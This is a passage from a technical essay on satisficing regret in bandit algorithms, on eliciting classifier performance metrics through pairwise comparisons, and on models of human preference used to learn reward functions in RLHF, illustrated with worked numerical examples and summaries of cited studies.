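Here gᵢ is how far the option is below the threshold, and *h* is how far the best option is above it. The number of choices doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a newcomer has the diner's tastes and threshold but doesn't know the meals, whose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Only D is below the threshold, so *g* is 3, *h* is 4 and the limit is about 4.04. Each D counts 3 towards that limit, so the newcomer can expect to eat D at most about 1.3 times, including the first try, however many years they use the canteen.

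The total stays finite because the chance that a good option's average is still below the threshold after *n* tries shrinks exponentially with *n*. The sum of these chances is finite, so on average the learner resumes searching only a limited number of times. A maximizer has no such stopping point, because an option that is good enough may not be the best.

This algorithm relies on the threshold being attainable. Michel and colleagues therefore designed another, Sat-UCB, which switches to a standard method when even its optimistic estimates of the options are all below the threshold. Its satisficing regret also stays below a fixed limit if the threshold is attainable. Otherwise, its ordinary regret grows logarithmically, like the standard method's. In a simulation with 20 options, four of them acceptable, Sat-UCB settled on an acceptable option while the standard method kept exploring unacceptable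 ones.

The limit becomes useless when an option is only just below the threshold, because 2/*g* grows without bound as *g* approaches zero. This is a serious problem for choices such as setting a price, where some options are always arbitrarily close to the threshold. Feng and colleagues solve it with an algorithm called SELECT, which works in rounds:

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, then pick one of its choices at random as a candidate.
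2. Try the candidate repeatedly to get a good estimate of its average reward.
3. Keep choosing it for as long as a cautious estimate of that average, the lower end of a confidence interval, stays at or above the threshold. Otherwise start a longer round.

Each round can add about twice as much satisficing regret as the one before. But once the rounds are long enough, the chance of needing another is at most a quarter, so the expected regret from each further round is about half that from the last. The expected total therefore has a finite limit, which depends on *h* and not on *g*. With a learning algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of choices, halving *h* about doubles this limit. If the threshold is unattainable, SELECT's guarantee for ordinary regret is nearly as good as that of the learning algorithm it uses.

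Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, extend these results to problems with several goals, each with its own threshold, and keep regret below a fixed limit. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, extend them to sequences of actions, and observe that many tasks have plenty of good solutions and no obvious best one.

### Whether to average before applying the threshold

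Satisficing regret can also depend on what counts as a single choice. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) considers learners with a limited budget. In one example, a learner can spend one unit of budget each period to earn a reward of 1, or do nothing and earn 0. The budget covers half the periods, so the best possible average reward is 0.5. The threshold is 0.25.

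Suppose there are 100 periods and the learner alternates between the two options. It earns 50, the most it can, so its ordinary regret is zero. But it earns nothing in 50 of the periods, falling 0.25 short of the threshold each time, so its total satisficing regret is 12.5. A budget can therefore make satisficing regret exceed ordinary regret, which can't happen without a budget when the threshold is attainable.

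Feng and colleagues let the learner choose a probability for each option and apply the threshold to the expected reward, because there may be no single option that is both good enough and within a limited budget. But this can produce odd scores. A learner that draws on its budget with a probability of 40% in every period has an expected reward of 0.4, so it has no satisficing regret while its budget lasts. It gets no reward in about 60 periods, which is more than the learner that alternates, yet it gets a better score.

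The same rule would give the canteen system that mixes A and D a satisficing regret of zero instead of 0.6, because its average of 8.6 is above the threshold. Michel and colleagues' stated definition also takes the average before calculating the shortfall, although their proofs count each option's shortfall separately.

Reverdy and colleagues suggest a way to decide whether to apply the threshold to the average or to each outcome. An animal that needs a certain amount of food each day can make up for a poor hour with a good one, so it makes sense to average over the day. When every choice has to be satisfactory on its own, the threshold should apply to each outcome. The diner wants a decent lunch every day, so the analyst should count each D as a shortfall. If the threshold were for the week's nutrition, averaging would be right.

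Feng and colleagues use this definition to extend SELECT to limited budgets. Their algorithm holds back part of the budget in case spending is higher than expected, and tests whether each candidate fits the budget as well as whether it is good enough. Total satisficing regret again stays below a fixed limit if the threshold is attainable within the budget.

### Who sets the threshold

All these algorithms take the threshold as given. Businesses often set it as a matter of policy. Feng and colleagues cite retailers who aim to have products in stock 90% to 95% of the time. But an analyst inferring a person's preferences has to estimate that person's own threshold, and the estimate may not apply in other settings. In the experiment with sums of money, for example, estimated thresholds rose with the number of options.

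It therefore makes sense to calculate satisficing regret for a range of thresholds. The diner does better than the mixed system until the threshold rises from 6 to about 8.7, so a small error in estimating the threshold wouldn't change their ranking. It would be unwise to let a system's developers set the threshold, since every chooser in the table gets a perfect score when it is 3.

If no option can reach the threshold, satisficing regret ranks choosers the same way as ordinary regret does, so it adds no information. With a threshold of 12, even always serving A falls short by 2, and every chooser's satisficing regret is its ordinary regret plus 2.

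Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi give this as one of two reasons for using ordinary regret in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. They also wanted to compare satisficing algorithms with a standard maximizing one on the same scale. Both reasons make sense for their simulations, where at most one option was acceptable because the threshold was either between the best and second-best options or at the maximum possible reward. If several options were acceptable, ordinary regret would penalize an algorithm for settling on any of them except the best.

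Their simulations also show what happens when no option can meet the threshold. The learner values each option by multiplying its share of past tries by the difference between its average reward and the threshold. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and options with few tries tend to have the highest values. The learner therefore keeps switching between options, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of choices. Lowering the threshold in response to the evidence reduced regret in simulations with eight options.

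However, scores can be misleading if the threshold changes. If the diner got used to bad lunches and lowered the threshold to 3, the satisficing regret of the mixed system would fall from 0.6 to zero without any improvement in the food. Analysts comparing systems over time should use the same threshold.

A fixed threshold may still be out of reach on some days. When only D is left, a system that serves it has a satisficing regret of 3, although no system could have done better. The analyst can correct for this by measuring the shortfall from the threshold or from the best available option, whichever is lower:

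max{min(*t*, best available utility) − u, 0}.

Under the corrected score, a satisficer who takes the best option when none is acceptable always scores zero. The score equals satisficing regret when the threshold is attainable and ordinary regret when it isn't. Sat-UCB and SELECT keep both kinds of regret low.

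## Finding out which measure of performance people use

Whoever scores a system has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. The people affected often have a view on this but can't put it into numbers. An analyst can instead show them pairs of systems, ask which system in each pair is better, and infer their measure of performance from the answers.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) formalized this approach as metric elicitation and applied it to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, such as patients with and without cancer. The person judges a classifier's whole record, whereas in inverse decision theory the analyst learns from decisions about individual patients.

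### The search with two classes

That record is the confusion matrix, a table of four numbers: cancers found, cancers missed, false alarms, and healthy patients correctly cleared. The numbers of patients with and without cancer are fixed, so the cancers found determine the cancers missed, and the healthy patients cleared determine the false alarms. Two numbers therefore determine the whole table, the share of all patients who are true positives (TP, cancers found) and the share who are true negatives (TN, healthy patients cleared). Each classifier is a point on a graph with these two shares as its axes.

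Many points on the graph are unachievable because the available information doesn't fully separate sick patients from healthy ones. Hiranandani and colleagues show that the achievable points form a lens-shaped region. Its two tips are the classifier that flags everybody and the one that flags nobody. The classifiers along its upper edge flag a patient when the probability of cancer is above some cut-off. Anyone who values both kinds of correct answer will like a point on this edge best.

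A linear metric gives each kind of correct answer a fixed weight:

score = (1 − *a*)·TP + *a*·TN, with *a* between 0 and 1.

The two weights define a direction on the graph, which points more towards TP the more the person worries about missed cancers. The best classifier is at the point where a line at right angles to this direction, slid outwards, last touches the region. The edge is curved, so there is only one such point. The cut-off there equals *a*, the same number as *c* in inverse decision theory, so an analyst who finds the person's favourite cut-off knows the weights.

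The score rises to a single peak along the upper edge and then falls, so the analyst can find the peak by repeated halving:

1. Take the full range of cut-offs and mark five classifiers, at the two ends, the middle and the quarter points.
2. Ask the person to compare each classifier with its neighbour, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range around the favourite.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and take its midpoint as the estimate of *a*.

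For example, suppose there are 3,200 patients whose probabilities of cancer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A doctor thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm, so *a* is 0.2. Give each false alarm one penalty point and each missed cancer four. The first five classifiers are:

| Cut-off | Missed cancers | False alarms | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
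| 0.25 | 100 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 900 | 100 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 | 6,400 |

The doctor likes the second classifier best, so the search continues between 0 and 0.5. The next four rounds narrow the range to 0.125–0.375, 0.125–0.25, 0.156–0.219 and 0.188–0.219. The midpoint is 0.203, which implies that the doctor considers a missed cancer 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm. This takes 20 answers, and each further round of four would halve the range. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

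The questions get harder as the range narrows. In the last round, the two best classifiers differ by about one point in 1,280. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore let the person answer wrongly whenever two scores differ by less than *w*, but assume correct answers otherwise. The error in the weights is then at most of order ε + √*w*, where ε is the width at which the search stops. The square root appears because the score is nearly flat around its peak, so classifiers with almost equal scores can have quite different cut-offs. The guarantee also requires enough patients with probabilities near the best cut-off, much as Laidlaw and Russell's does.

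The method also works for some metrics that are ratios, such as the F1 score, which ignores true negatives. For these metrics, the analyst also searches the lower edge for the classifier that the person likes least.

### When several classifiers are good enough

Suppose the doctor's true ratio is 4, meaning that a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor accepts any classifier with up to 1,360 penalty points, and takes the one on the left of the screen if both are acceptable. Every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3 is then acceptable. If the lower cut-off is always on the left, the search ends at 0.109 and the analyst infers a ratio of about 8. If the higher cut-off is always on the left, the search ends at 0.297 and the analyst infers a ratio of 2.4.

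Shuffling the sides would remove the bias, but the estimate would then fall somewhere between these two results by chance. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) suggests repeating each question and taking the majority answer when people are probably, but not certainly, right. That wouldn't help either. If the doctor has no reason to pick one acceptable classifier over another, the majority answer is as random as a single answer.

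The guarantee covers this doctor, who never passes over a classifier that is better by more than 80 points. But with *w* that large, it ensures only a rough estimate. A less demanding doctor who accepted classifiers up to 1,600 points worse than the alternative, and always saw the lower cut-off on the left, would appear to think a missed cancer is 63 times as bad as a false alarm.

For the same patients, each estimate leads to a classifier that the doctor in question finds acceptable, so the satisficing regret is zero. Like the merged cut-offs at the clinic, the estimates do harm when someone applies them elsewhere.

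### Ten people and a cancer test

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with real people. Ten participants, all in their twenties and with at least some graduate education, compared pairs of classifiers for breast cancer. Flow charts and bar charts showed what each classifier would do with 100 patients. A computer ran the search in the background, then asked 15 more questions about random pairs to check the result.

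For six of the ten participants, the estimates put a missed cancer at six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. Across all ten, the ratio ranged from 1.8 to 31. The two participants at 31 were so close to the end of the scale that they may have disregarded false alarms completely. The search stopped at a width of 0.05, which was too coarse to distinguish that from a very heavy weight on missed cancers.

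The inferred metric agreed with participants' answers to the check questions 73% to 100% of the time, and 91% on average. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline, and the check was probably too easy. According to Hiranandani, the random pairs came from a small circle around the middle of the achievable region. In about half of such pairs, one classifier is better on both counts, so any sensible weights give the same answer. A metric that ignored false alarms would agree with a typical participant's inferred metric on about 95% of the pairs, and plain accuracy would agree on about 80%. The study therefore shows that people can answer these questions, but it is weak evidence that the inferred weights are right.

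In interviews afterwards, every participant said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two classifiers than to give a number, which is the main argument for the method. They also seemed to take longer when the two classifiers had close scores, and some said these pairs were hard to decide. That fits the assumption that people make errors mainly on such pairs.

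One participant reported minimizing missed cancers unless the number of false alarms became very large. This sounds more like a threshold than a fixed trade-off between the two mistakes, and a linear metric can't represent it. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the search to curved metrics, in which the weight on a mistake can change with the number of mistakes. A curve could approximate this participant's rule better, although a sharp threshold would still be hard to fit. The interface also required participants to choose one of the two classifiers, so they couldn't answer that either was acceptable.

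### More than two classes

A classifier with *k* classes has a table with *k*² entries. The total for each true class is fixed, which leaves *k*² − *k* kinds of mistake, each with its own weight. That means 6 weights for three classes, 12 for four and 90 for ten.

Hiranandani describes an alternative that requires fewer questions. It gives weight only to the correct answers for each class, so there are *k* weights. The analyst compares class 1 with each other class in turn, using classifiers that predict only those two classes. Each comparison is a two-class search that finds the ratio of the two classes' weights, so *k* − 1 searches are enough.

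The full set of weights needs a different method because the achievable region can have flat sides, where many classifiers are equally good. Hiranandani instead picks a sphere inside the region and asks only about points on its surface, where each direction again has one best point. The search adjusts one angle at a time and goes round all of them twice. At a tolerance of 0.01, Hiranandani's formulas give these numbers of questions:

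| Classes | Weights on correct answers only | Questions | Weights on every kind of mistake | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 56 | 6 | 320 |
| 4 | 4 | 84 | 12 | 704 |
| 10 | 10 | 252 | 90 | 5,696 |

It's unrealistic to expect anyone to answer 5,696 questions about tables with 100 entries, and even 320 is a lot to ask of a busy doctor. But the metric that takes fewer questions to find treats all mistakes about a class as equally bad. If the classes are healthy, mildly ill and severely ill, calling a severely ill patient healthy counts the same as calling them mildly ill. The same kind of merging misled the analysts at the clinic with a third action.

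The guarantees again allow wrong answers when two scores are close. For the full metric, the sphere also has to be large compared with the score differences that the person may get wrong. If a classifier can barely tell the classes apart, the sphere can only be small, and every point on it performs about the same. A person who satisfices might accept all of them, and their answers would then give no information about the weights.

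Hiranandani tested the methods for several classes on simulated answers. With a dataset of 78,823 cases in three classes and 100 randomly chosen metrics, the less demanding search recovered every weight to within 0.12. It did worse with less data, because the classifiers' error rates were less certain.

*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the less demanding method to metrics that include features outside the table, such as a classifier's price or speed. It too used synthetic data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) applies a related procedure to classifiers that can return several labels when a prediction is uncertain, to find out how much imprecision a person wants.

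*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked crowd workers which of seven performance and fairness metrics they preferred for a job-matching system, and found five clusters of opinion. Two clusters had no particular preferences among the fairness metrics, and the other three disagreed about which ones mattered. Some clusters also favoured specificity (the share of negatives that a model correctly rules out) over sensitivity (the share of positives it finds), and others the reverse. A single metric for the whole group would have hidden these disagreements.

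### Judging a sequence of actions

A similar question arises when people compare two segments of behaviour, such as short clips of a robot moving. Developers who learn a reward function from these comparisons usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of the rewards within each segment as that segment's utility.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also consider where a segment leads. In their example, a vehicle loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, though most people would surely favour the first.

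In their rival model, people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that deviates less from optimal action. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from that position. Suppose both segments start four steps from the goal:

| Segment | V(start) | Summed reward | V(end) | Regret |
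|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −4 | −2 | −6 | 4 |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in regret into a 98% chance that the first segment is preferred. When chance affects the outcome, regret depends on each action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. The summed-reward model would instead predict a preference for the winning ticket.

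#### What each model can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments reveal which behaviour is optimal. These comparisons do not always reveal it if people judge by summed reward.

One failure involves a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some prize. People who judge consistently by summed reward will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so these preferences don't show whether the person would want an agent to take it.

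The other main failure occurs in tasks that can end early. If the analyst adds 2 to the reward for every step in the vehicle example, the difference in total reward between any two segments of equal length stays the same, so the new reward fits the comparisons just as well. But each step now earns +1 instead of -1, so the best plan is to avoid the goal forever. Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing the best plan also changes which segments deviate from it.

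#### What people preferred

To see which model describes real judgements, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare segments of a delivery van's route on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants first learned these amounts and practised driving the van. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

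The preferences followed regret more closely than summed reward. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to better driving, even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment, at least in a task they have just practised. It is less clear whether they judge by regret in unfamiliar tasks, where they may not recognize the best action. The researchers deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most positions, so participants couldn't always have known it, yet the model still did well. But the grid was small and everyone knew the rewards, which is rarely the case when a developer needs to learn them.

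The difference between the models matters less for most current language model training, which treats a whole response as a single action. It would matter more for training that compares long sequences of actions.

#### When both segments are good enough

Participants in the delivery study could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a vote for each segment and left out "can't tell". Neither answer shows whether the person saw no difference or saw one and didn't mind it.

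Suppose a participant accepts any segment with a regret of up to 2, and picks at random when both are acceptable. An optimal segment and one that wastes two steps would each be chosen half the time, and the analyst would conclude that wasted steps don't matter to the participant. The proof that regret identifies the best behaviour no longer applies, because it requires people to choose the segment with less regret more than half the time. An analyst using the summed-reward model would similarly conclude, wrongly, that the two segments have equal reward. As with the canteen diner's threshold, this matters only if the participant would be glad of a faster route.

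Letting people say that they have no preference avoids forcing a random choice, but these answers are hard to predict. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested a system that predicts individual people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It correctly predicted 55% to 68% of actual preferences, but only 24% of "no preference" answers about helpfulness and 36% of those about harmlessness. A developer who replaced human judges with such a system would often record a preference where the person had none.

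### Training people to fit the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, an analyst can try to get people to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this, without trying to change what people value:

- Showing people the summed reward or regret of each segment brought their answers close to the chosen model. This works only as a demonstration, because an analyst who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.
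- Teaching people to judge by one of the models also worked well in the task where they learned it. In a follow-up experiment that asked them to apply the training to a new task, they failed to conform to one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.
- Rewording the question had smaller effects, which were significant for only some models in some settings.

The second method is the most useful in principle, but it is seriously limited because it did not carry over to another task. Developers would want to train people on a task with known rewards and then learn from their judgements on one where the rewards are unknown.

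The results also show that people's answers depend on how the analyst asks. Someone who judges by summed reward after one training course and by regret after another can give opposite answers about the same two segments, even though their values haven't changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compare collecting preferences to designing a survey.

None of the models they taught includes an acceptance threshold. Training might persuade a satisficer to look for the better segment even when both are good enough, which would make the inferred rewards more accurate. But the answers would no longer show what the person finds acceptable, so an analyst who also wants to know that would have to ask separately.

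### Separating goals from beliefs

People who judge where a segment leads may be wrong about it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that the regret model then mistakes false beliefs for unusual goals. They propose that people compare

summed reward + V(end),

where V is now the reward that the person expects to follow, whether or not they are right.

Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose the grid is a row of seven squares, with the robot on the second and treasure worth 10 on the seventh, and each step costs 1. Segment A goes one step left, to the end of the row. Segment B goes two steps right. Some people think that a robot leaving the left end reappears at the right end, next to the start of the row:

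| Belief | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| The left end is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

Both groups want the treasure, but the first prefers A and the second prefers B. If the row doesn't wrap around, an analyst who assumes that everyone knows this and that everyone judges by regret will infer that the first group values something at the left end. Marklund and Van Roy's method estimates rewards and expectations separately, so it can attribute the choice of A to a false belief about what happens next.

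They prove that the rewards recovered in this way match the person's goals if the person's judgements of segments are consistent with some belief about the future. One condition is that the person thinks a segment has no permanent effect on what happens later. The method also works if people judge by summed reward, which amounts to expecting no reward after the segment. If people judge by regret, it works only when their beliefs about the environment are correct.

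This flexibility requires more data. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people had the same goal but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The method recovered nearly the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is over eight times as many choices as Knox and colleagues collected from 50 people. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same place, because the expectations then cancelled out. Marklund and Van Roy did not test the method on real people.

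It also assumes that people choose at random only when they value both segments equally. Suppose someone who believes the row wraps around is content with any segment worth at least 5. They would pick A and B equally often, although they value A at 8 and B at 5. The method can separate goals from beliefs, but it has no term for satisficing, so the analyst would have to explain the even split with different rewards or different expectations, and might conclude that the person doubts the shortcut.
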